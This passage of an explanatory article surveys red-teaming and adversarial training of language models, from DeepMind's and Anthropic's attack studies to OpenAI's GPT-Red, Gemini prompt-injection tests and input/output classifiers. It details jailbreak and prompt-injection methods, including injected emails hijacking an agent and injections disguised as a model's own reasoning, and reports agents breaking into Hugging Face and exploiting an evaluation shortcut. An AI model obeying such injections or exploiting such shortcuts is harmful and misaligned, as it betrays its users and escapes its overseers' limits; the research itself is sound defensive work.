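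Astral Codex Ten discusses what would follow if the filter had worked. Redwood could show its classifier a snippet and check its decision directly. Developers who want to know how an AI agent would behave with control of a nuclear arsenal can't put it in charge of one thousands of times, and a capable agent might recognize a staged version. They also can't rely on asking the agent, just as a politician who promises not to become a dictator may still become one after winning power. Developers would therefore also need to make the agent believe the situation was real and to tell whether it was honest about its plans. Christiano's relaxed adversarial training was meant to address this problem, which the story task did not involve.

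Ziegler said that Redwood did not correct its mistakes and continue because changing the task and training the generator would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler problems. It moved to tasks in which a program could detect every failure immediately, such as deciding whether every bracket in a string has a partner, an example Ziegler gave to Astral Codex Ten. Because the team no longer had to wait for people, it could run many more rounds. It planned to test its diagnosis by studying whether a model has to train on the worst failures or can learn to resist them from milder ones, how often it needs retraining, and whether any simple form of relaxed adversarial training works.

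## Using language models to find failures

Redwood relied on people to think up its attacks and to check every one. Automated red-teaming uses software for both. An attacker, usually a language model, writes test inputs, and the target, the model under test, answers them. A judge then scores each answer for harm. The judge can be a classifier, another language model or a few lines of code. A reward rule turns the scores into a signal for improving the attacker.

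If p is the attacker's probability distribution over inputs, and r(x, y) is the judge's score for answer y to input x, the basic aim is

max over p of the average of r(x, y), for x drawn from p and y from the target.

An attacker can maximise this average by repeating one input that always works. Developers want to find many different failures, so the reward has to favour variety as well as success.

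### Four ways to write an attack

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the DeepMind system that later work built on. The target was a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker was Gopher with a different prompt. The judge was a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher trained to predict whether a chatbot's reply was offensive, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots.

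The simplest way to generate attacks was to prompt a language model for them. The team gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote 500,000 different questions. Of these, 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew offensive replies. Finding a prompt to test for a new behaviour typically took only a few minutes.

The other three methods built on those results. In one, the team added five of the generated questions to the prompt as examples and asked for more. It chose each example with a probability proportional to e^(r/0.1), where r is the score of the reply, so a question whose reply scored 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply scored 0. In another, the team trained the attacker further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. Both methods drew such replies more often than the original prompt, but the extra training made the questions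 less varied.

The last method was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive, so it rose steeply as r approached 1. To keep the attacker from settling on a single question, the team added a penalty that grew as the attacker's output distribution drifted from where it started, and weighted this penalty by α, a number between 0 and 1.

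At α = 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, which worked well. At α = 0.4, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset. No method produced questions that were both the most effective and the most varied.

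The automated questions also exposed different failures than the human-written questions did. About 36% of the human adversaries' questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions from the simple prompt and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Offensive replies to innocent questions matter more to ordinary users, who aren't trying to provoke the model. Some failures had obvious fixes. For example, one joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in Gopher's training text, and developers could delete it before training the next model.

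A short program was enough to detect some failures. The team searched for replies that leaked 13 or more consecutive words from the training text and found 1,709. Another program found phone numbers in 3,206 of 100,000 replies. Some were real numbers for suicide helplines or hospitals, which the chatbot gave out in the wrong context or as its own.

### Why Redwood's attacker failed

Redwood's own attempt to train a language model as an attacker failed partly because it had no judge to grade the attacks. Ziegler and colleagues thought that any model able to do this would have become their new classifier, and that they would then have needed an even better judge to attack that one.

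DeepMind avoided the problem because its chatbot and the classifier judging it had different tasks. Recognising a rude reply is easier than holding a conversation without ever giving one, so a small classifier could find faults in a chatbot 200 times its size. The method could also work even if the classifier made mistakes, since people could check the replies it flagged.

As a workaround, Redwood trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for writing snippets on which they strongly disagreed. At least one classifier had to be wrong about each such snippet, but the reward did not depend on which. Often one classifier had mistakenly flagged a harmless snippet, whereas Redwood wanted injuries that a classifier had missed. The attacker also repeated itself. The team tried two training algorithms before giving up and collected no rigorous data, so the abandoned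 experiment is not good evidence that the idea can't work.

Redwood's argument against a separate judge also holds only if the judge would be practical to run in deployment. A large, slow model could have graded attacks during training without replacing the classifier. Redwood used people to grade attacks, and they couldn't work as fast as reinforcement learning requires.

### Attacks written by people

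The largest manual effort of the same year needed no automatic judge because the attackers did the judging. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation in which the worker tried to get an AI assistant to behave badly. At every turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The team let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

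Showing two replies gave the workers twice as many chances to catch a bad one. It also produced pairs of replies labeled by which was worse. The team used these pairs to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is.

The workers attacked models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which one they were talking to. Each size came in four types:

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation in its prompt;
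- a model whose prompt contained 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that the preference model rated least harmful;
- a model that Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high scores from the same preference model.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, but size made no clear difference for the other three types. The models with rejection sampling, which is close to the method Redwood used for its story filter, were the hardest to attack at every size, though they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. A chatbot that dodges a question has failed at its task, whereas a story generator can choose another sentence and still continue the story.

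Prompting the model with 14 sample conversations gave no significant protection over the plain model. The same prompt had looked like an effective safety measure in Anthropic's earlier tests, which used fixed questions. Unlike those questions, the workers could adapt to the model they were testing.

People also tended to repeat themselves, because about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, went to the largest model with the 14 sample conversations, because Anthropic was using those attacks to train the preference model.

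### Rewarding variety

DeepMind's attacker repeated itself because any offensive reply earned the reward, and finding a new kind earned nothing extra. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) split the work between two models. A language model first generated thousands of specific goals, such as getting the target to explain how to launder money. For each goal, it also wrote a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether the text explained money laundering. A second model then learned to write attacks for whichever goal it received.

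The attacker made a series of attempts at each goal, and training rewarded it for trying something new each time. The full reward was a product:

R = success × similarity to an example attack × novelty × brevity.

Multiplying the terms prevents an attacker from offsetting a very low score on one with high scores on the others. The similarity term applied only to the first attempt, where it kept the attacker close to an example written for that goal. These examples were already varied. From the second attempt on, a novelty term replaced it, equal to 1 minus the new attack's similarity to the most similar earlier attack. The team added the brevity term because attackers had learned to appear novel by padding their prompts with arbitrary text.

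Novelty also had a loophole, because a similarity measure scores two requests for a satirical newspaper column as different when their subjects differ, even though the trick is the same. The team therefore took the list of numbers that represents each attack's meaning, removed the part that encoded the goal, and compared only the remainder, which it treated as style.

The table gives the results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. A variety score near 0 means the attacks were almost identical.

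| Attacker | Success rate | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning on a general harm score | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same, with a penalty for resembling earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Specific goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Specific goals, series of attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Specific goals, series of attempts, novelty of style only | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

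The second row is essentially DeepMind's method and shows a more extreme form of the same trade-off. OpenAI's method recovered much of the variety with a modest loss of success, although results differed considerably between training runs.

The success rates, however, come from OpenAI's general-purpose moderation classifier, which measures whether a reply is harmful in any way. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply did the specific thing the attacker was after, success fell to 15% for the single-attempt version and 3% for the versions with a series of attempts. Training had combined both scores, but the attackers had mostly learned to elicit replies that the classifier would score as harmful, regardless of the specific goal. The variety scores were also unreliable, since attacks from the method in the third row looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their scores.

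The method had no such conflict on prompt injections, which use instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads to divert it from its user's task. No general classifier can detect these, because a reply that suits one user's request may be a sign of hijacking if another user receives it. The goal-specific question was therefore the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained attacker, and their attacks were nearly as varied as the untrained attacker's.

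### Attacks on agents

Once OpenAI's models could act on a user's behalf, the company used its automated attackers mainly for prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacker built to hijack the agent in the Atlas web browser. Before committing to an attack, the attacker could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again.

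In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI gives no success rates, so it is hard to tell how often the attacks worked.

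Perez and colleagues had warned that outsiders could automate attacks too, and would need only one to succeed. They also listed three advantages a company has over outsiders. It can query its own model without limit, look inside it, and fix failures before anyone else finds them. OpenAI's simulator uses all three, including access to the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders never see.

DeepMind's paper had also suggested training the attacker and the target together. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, did this at OpenAI with about as much computing power as the company spends on reinforcement learning for one of its main models. Each round has the same steps:

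1. The system picks a task for the target, a goal for the attacker (such as stealing a password-like key), and one place where the attacker may insert text, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacker tests drafts on the target and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, in which case the attacker earns nothing.
4. The target carries on with its task from the point where it reads the attack.
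5. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal, and the target earns one if it resisted and finished the original task. Both then train on the result.

Requiring the target to finish its task serves the same purpose as Redwood's second criterion for high-stakes reliability, because a target that refused everything would earn little.

In early runs with a single target, the attacker again became repetitive, often settling on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many targets with different strengths worked better, because it had to probe each one for its particular weakness. The team trained an early version against nine fixed models, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor them to each target.

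The finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Training was only part of the reason, because GPT-Red could also test its drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, did about as well as the human contestants without that access and substantially better with it. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both had access, and in a separate test of ten data-theft tasks, it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

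GPT-Red also worked against a real AI agent, which runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office as a small business and takes orders over a messaging service. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The attack included false information that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

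### What the 2026 system cards report

By the second half of 2026, system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, routinely included tests with automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests with attacks from GPT-Red and other attacker models. Astra had been trained against attacks of this kind, so OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker not used in training. In a harder test, other new attackers held long conversations with the model and adjusted to its answers. When attackers had n attempts, Astra passed only if it withstood all n, which is closer to Redwood's standard than an average would be.

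In OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, used 1,810 attacks from its own public contests to estimate that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the predecessor.

OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts, so the two figures measure different things. But if each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of working, at least one of 15 attempts would work only about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own. A model's resistance to its developer's attackers is a poor guide to its resistance to attackers built by others.

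OpenAI also used automated attacks to improve how well the safeguards around GPT-5.6 cover universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a domain.

### Fooling the judge

An attacker can earn its reward by exposing a weakness in either the target or the judge, and the training signal looks the same in both cases. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem. They found what they describe as anecdotal evidence that a judge asked narrow, goal-specific questions is harder to fool than a general harm classifier.

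Wallace and colleagues deal with this problem case by case. Their jailbreak judge scores answers by how close they come to the most harmful one possible. An attacker could score well by putting the forbidden material in its own prompt and asking only for a translation, but a user who already had the material would learn nothing from the answer. The team therefore rejects such attacks and any that don't resemble a plausible conversation. Each filter blocks a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Prompt injections are often simpler to judge because a program can check whether the target revealed a secret code.

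Judges also miss failures. Perez and colleagues point out that if a judge raises too many false alarms, people can review what it flags, but they never see the failures it misses.

These errors matter more as models improve. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on a set of human-written prompt injections, the judge recorded one successful injection, but a person checked it and found that the judge was wrong. A single error would hardly affect the score of a model that failed often, but here it was the only recorded failure.

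### Failures that nobody scored

A judge designed to detect hate speech won't detect misinformation, however many attacks it grades. Perez and colleagues recommend using judges that cover many harms and surveying broadly what could go wrong, and they present automated attacks as a complement to manual testing. Even for GPT-Red, which outperformed human contestants, people chose the goals and settings. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that it misses.

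A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic calls the model its most robust yet on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, but also reports that an automated audit found a slight overall increase in misaligned behaviour.

Some tests exist only because a failure happened first. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on very difficult hacking problems in an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test with similar problems and a tempting shortcut in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI also began testing whether agents seek out and obey messages from other agents. Those tests do not yet cover communication between agents working for the same user in OpenAI's coding tool, which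 the company had already noticed internally.

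## Training a model on the attacks that beat it

Once an attacker has found inputs that make a model fail, developers can train the model to handle them properly. *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's self-play attacker, exists largely for this purpose. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes pairing automated attacks with retraining as common practice in industry and research.

For a jailbreak, the right response is usually to refuse. For a prompt injection, it is to ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. Let H′ be the material an agent has read, including the injection, and let a be the action it should take next. The simplest repair, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

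−log P(a | H′, θ),

which makes the right action more likely even when the injection is present. *PIPETTE* lists three other methods. Preference optimisation trains the model to favour a good response over a hijacked one. Distillation trains it to copy a teacher model that reads the same material without the injection. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act, then rewards it if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

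All four methods need known attacks, and the hope is that the repair will also cover undiscovered ones, but it may not. A model that learns to refuse a role-play about explosives may have learned to recognise requests for dangerous instructions, or only that role-play. Either would give a perfect score on the training examples. Redwood suspected that its filter had learned the attackers' style of editing.

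### Why Anthropic turned to classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model using jailbreaks that had succeeded against it. The improvement did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code, so a model might refuse a request made in ordinary prose but comply with the same request in a programming task. The paper gives no figures for these preliminary experiments, so the size of the gap is unclear. It adds that developers routinely fine-tune models such as Claude and Llama 3 on red-teaming attacks, but that these models remain vulnerable to several universal jailbreaks.

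Another experiment in the paper suggests that safety training provided little protection on its own. The team assembled thousands of jailbreak attempts on ten questions about chemical weapons and kept only prompts that got harmful answers from a model without safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its usual safety training but no classifiers, blocked 14% of them. The set included attacks designed to get past classifiers, so it was harder to block than ordinary misuse.

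These limits led the team to build separate classifiers, which developers can also update without changing how they train the model being guarded. Building the classifiers still involved adversarial training, because Anthropic trained them partly on attacks written by a language model. They therefore have to generalise to new attacks too.

### Gemini and attackers that adapt

Google DeepMind tried to make its Gemini models themselves resistant to prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company tests and trains them for tasks that involve reading a user's private data alongside material from strangers.

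DeepMind built a suite of adaptive, automated attackers that propose injections, test them on Gemini, and keep or revise the most promising versions based on its responses. The company then fine-tuned Gemini on injections of this kind.

Adaptive attackers matter because a static test, which replays a fixed list of attacks, can make a weak defence look strong. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe two demonstrations from 2025 in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve popular defences and raised the success rate from nearly zero, under static attacks, to more than 90%. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that got prompt injections past Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, then among the strongest models.

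*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, claims robustness only against static attacks. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attacker, but against most of the models it never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They left these runs out of their results because an attacker's failure to learn isn't evidence that a defence works.

### The same contest in 2026

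When researchers replayed attacks from Gray Swan's public contest on recent Gemini models, fewer than 1% worked, so by autumn 2026 the problem seemed almost solved for Gemini. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a harder test of 100 scenarios, in which a group of AI agents searched for an injection and shared what they learned.

The attackers' goals were mostly harmless. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker uses an injection to try to make it log somebody's blood pressure as well. To pass this test, a model has to recognise that the instruction did not come from the user, because the action itself is usually not dangerous.

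The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model withstood every attempt, for a weaker and a stronger attacker. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
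| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon withstood everything the three Flash models tried in 150 attempts, so a developer who tested it only with those attackers would have found no failures. But it failed in about a third of the scenarios when Argon itself was the attacker and had the full budget of attempts. The model's own resistance therefore depends heavily on which model is attacking it. These figures don't show how often an attack on the finished product would hurt anyone, because the team had switched off the defences that Google places around the model, and an agent might resist a harmful instruction more firmly than a pointless one.

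This makes the choice of attacker important in academic work, where budgets are smaller. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker directly against each defended model, which is a much better test than replaying old attacks. But that attacker has only 1.5 billion parameters, so withstanding it would be little evidence that a model could withstand an attacker like Argon.

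*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents against adaptive injections in a simulated web, then tested them against Kimi K3, a stronger attacker that had played no part in the training. The original agent completed 74.9% of its tasks without any attack and 23.0% when Kimi K3 could insert one injection per task. Under the same attack, the agent completed 29.7% after one round of training, 30.3% after two and 30.7% after three. The training helped against an unfamiliar attacker, but it recovered only a small part of the loss, and most of the gain came in the first round.

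### Attacking the activations

Another way to cover unknown attacks is to let the attacker alter the model's internal computation instead of searching for text. Christiano suggested this as one way to do relaxed adversarial training, which was meant for failures that no attacker can trigger with a real input. Latent adversarial training works similarly. An attacker changes the model's activations as it reads a prompt, and the model is trained to behave well despite the changes.

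Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a version aimed at specific failures. For each harmful request x, they collected a refusal y and a harmful answer z. Write f(x) for the activations that the request produces, g for the rest of the model, and L for the loss, which is low when the model is likely to give a particular answer. The attacker looks for a change δ to the activations that achieves

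min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), z), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and the model then trains to achieve

min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The attacker changes the model's activations to push it towards the harmful answer, and training teaches the model to refuse anyway. Activations vary continuously, as pixels do, so the attacker can again use the gradient of the loss to find a change within a set limit ε. The prompt stays the same, so nobody has to check whether its meaning has changed.

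The team applied the attack at four layers spread through the network and combined it with a similar attack on the numbers that represent the words as they enter the model. The table shows how often six kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after training.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | Refusal training with both internal attacks |
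|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for trigger words (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Automated search for a text string (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG combined with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

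Refusal training alone lowered the success rates of five of the attacks but seems to have made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding the internal attacks brought all six success rates below their starting points, although the training had used none of the six. It also slightly lowered the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

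The method also took little compute. On the older Llama 2, a rival method that searches for attack strings throughout training needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model and gave similar or worse protection on nearly every measure. The true attack success rates may be lower than those in the table, because the automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. However, Sheshadri and colleagues still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand, though they describe this as relatively difficult.

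Christiano wanted the attacker in relaxed adversarial training to describe a class of inputs that an overseer could understand and judge. This form of it changes the activations without describing any inputs, and nobody knows whether a real prompt would produce those changes. If the limit on the change, ε, is too large, the model trains against states it will never be in, and if it is too small, real attacks may push the model further than its training did. The team chose ε by trying different values. It also tested the method on models with hidden triggers, which are closer to the case Christiano had in mind.

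*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) changes the activations without training an attacker. The idea is to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful text, whatever prompt produced them. If h stands for the original model's activations on some text and h′ for the retrained model's, training minimises

max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text and ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text.

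The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore turns the model's activations on harmful text away from their old direction and leaves its other activations roughly unchanged. To check this, the researchers gave the trained Llama 3 8B the beginning of a harmful answer and compared its activations with the original model's. The directions had separated as intended, but the activations had often also grown much larger, which the training had not aimed for.

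Both methods could cover more attacks than training on a list of prompts, because many different prompts may lead to the same internal state. But in 2025 Sharma and colleagues doubted that either method alone would work as well as classifiers against universal jailbreaks, though they left this as an open question and did not test it.

### Reasoning about the rules

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can use this to teach rules instead of examples, and a rule could in principle cover an attack nobody has seen. In deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns the text of its safety rules and learns to reason about them before responding.

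OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is the rule most relevant to prompt injection. It ranks instructions by source, with the system's own settings first, then the developer, the user and, last, anything a tool returns. Wallace and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for an agenda for a children's football camp, and a web page contains an instruction to add a stranger's bank details for the fees. GPT-5.1 reasoned that the payment instruction was a requirement and included the bank details. GPT-5.6 identified the instruction as malicious in its reasoning and ignored it.

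But GPT-5.1 had also trained to follow the hierarchy. It failed partly because an early version of GPT-Red disguised injections as the target's own chain of thought, so that the target treated the attacker's conclusions as its own. Training on the hierarchy helped little when the model misjudged where the text came from, and it took adversarial training to correct that. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

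A model's reasoning can also give useful information to an attacker who can read it. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of attacks by another copy of itself when its reasoning was hidden, and 61% when the attacker could read it. Against the same attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 100% and 92%. Longer reasoning also costs money and makes users wait, which is why Sharma and colleagues treat it as a complement to classifiers. It has not been enough so far, since Argon failed in a third of the scenarios even with a high level of reasoning.

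### Larger models and constant retraining

Redwood blamed its disappointing results partly on a small classifier, only a few thousand adversarial examples and too little retraining. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 removed all three limits. Wallace and colleagues argue that fixed collections of attacks are too small and that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them, so they trained attackers and defenders together.

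A controlled experiment on smaller models compared three attackers: an ordinary language model with a prompt, the same model able to test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning as the defender improved. The third produced the most robust defender on tests outside the training data, and did so fastest. The attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to block a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Redwood had hoped, in its retrospective, that more frequent retraining would create this cycle.

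OpenAI also tested how well GPT-5.6 resisted attacks it had not been trained on. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which the model uses many tools to work on software. GPT-5.6's resistance to the held-back attacks rose above 50%, reaching 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in scenarios from the 2025 contest, fewer than 4% succeeded.

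OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which appear in the conversation itself. The model had trained against GPT-Red, and it did far better on these attacks than on the held-out ones. The gap does not cleanly measure overfitting, because the tests differ in kind and scoring errors kept any model from reaching 100% on some of them. OpenAI also found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals, so GPT-5.6 had not become more robust simply by doing less.

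The evidence that larger models are more robust is more mixed. In Anthropic's early red-teaming, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, and Gemini 4 Argon is far more robust than the Flash models. But Kimi K3 and the other open-weight models in DeepMind's test are also highly capable, and they resisted at most 5% of Argon's attacks. Capability seems to help only when developers use it to train for robustness.

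Better models also make better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison in which each Gemini model attacks itself, with 150 attempts per scenario. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 82%, 3.8 Flash in 73% and 4 Argon in 87%. Since the large jump between the first two models, defence has roughly kept pace with attack but has not moved clearly ahead. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Argon is not a Flash model, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that greater capability alone will decide whether attack or defence wins.

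The gains from adversarial training carry over to new tasks and unfamiliar attackers, so the model learns more than a list of known attacks. But the gains are smaller in those cases, and a stronger attacker can still find failures. Google's security team plans for this. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. OpenAI likewise keeps searching for new attacks on its Atlas browser agent and patching what it finds.

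Anthropic's discouraging experience and OpenAI's encouraging one also concern different problems. Anthropic was trying to stop jailbreaks, while OpenAI got its best results on prompt injections. A program can often check whether a prompt injection worked, and the right response to one is to carry on with the task. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, so its success does not yet show that the same method would have solved Anthropic's problem.

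## Classifiers that read the input and the output

Anthropic's classifiers leave the guarded model unchanged and check the text on either side of it. An input classifier scores the user's prompt x before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer y, usually while the model is still writing it. The user gets the whole answer only if

s_in(x) < t_in and s_out(y) < t_out,

where each s is a classifier's score and each t is its threshold. Otherwise the system refuses the request or cuts the answer off partway.

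Filtering outputs is simpler than making the model itself robust. A robust model has to respond well to any prompt, and an attacker can disguise a request in many ways. But an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs an answer that contains them, so an output classifier can look for those instructions however the request was disguised. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Kim and colleagues that output filtering would stop many of the jailbreaks then in use. The classifier also has only one task to learn, whereas a chatbot has to learn to refuse without losing its other abilities. And a single prompt has to make the guarded model give the harmful answer in a form that the classifier misses.

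This reasoning has a gap, which attackers later exploited: they can get the model to disguise its answer too.

### Filters for offensive text

Researchers trained filters against human attackers before Redwood did. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau et al., 2019) describes a classifier for offensive messages at Facebook AI Research. The team first trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn up to five points a session, with two tries for each point. After every 1,000 such messages, the team retrained the classifier and the workers attacked it again. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

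To test whether the attacks mattered or any extra data would have helped, the team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. It compared the classifiers by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On attacks from all three rounds, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6, and the one trained on the other messages scored 41.8. The attacks contained much less swearing than the other messages and more negation and figurative language, which the second classifier had seldom seen. But training on attacks lowered the score on the original Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

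The workers then attacked the best classifier by adding a reply to an existing conversation, and their average score rose again, to 2.89. A reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but dangerous when someone has just asked whether to hurt themselves. The same type of classifier scored 59.0 when it read only the reply and 66.4 when it read the conversation as well. Ziegler and colleagues describe this project as the closest precedent for Redwood's use of human attackers.

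OpenAI's main problem with its moderation classifier was that harmful text was rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Labelling prompts at random would waste almost all the labellers' time. Instead, the team used the current classifier to help choose what to label next. They took some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

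The team also had GPT-3 write examples of rare categories, which helped when people labelled the results. It then tried adding twice as much synthetic text as it had labelled data, labelling each example according to what it had asked GPT-3 to write. This made the classifier worse, and the team suspected that errors in these labels were the cause. Anthropic's method later relied on much the same kind of label.

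*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Meta built by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter language model. The classifier reads the forbidden categories in its prompt, so a developer can edit them without retraining. To train it to follow the list it was given, the team sometimes deleted the category that an example violated and changed the example's label to safe.

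Llama Guard also classifies users' messages and models' replies as separate tasks. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is acceptable, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is not. Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses for the project, starting with prompts from attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected at Anthropic.

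### A single forbidden subject

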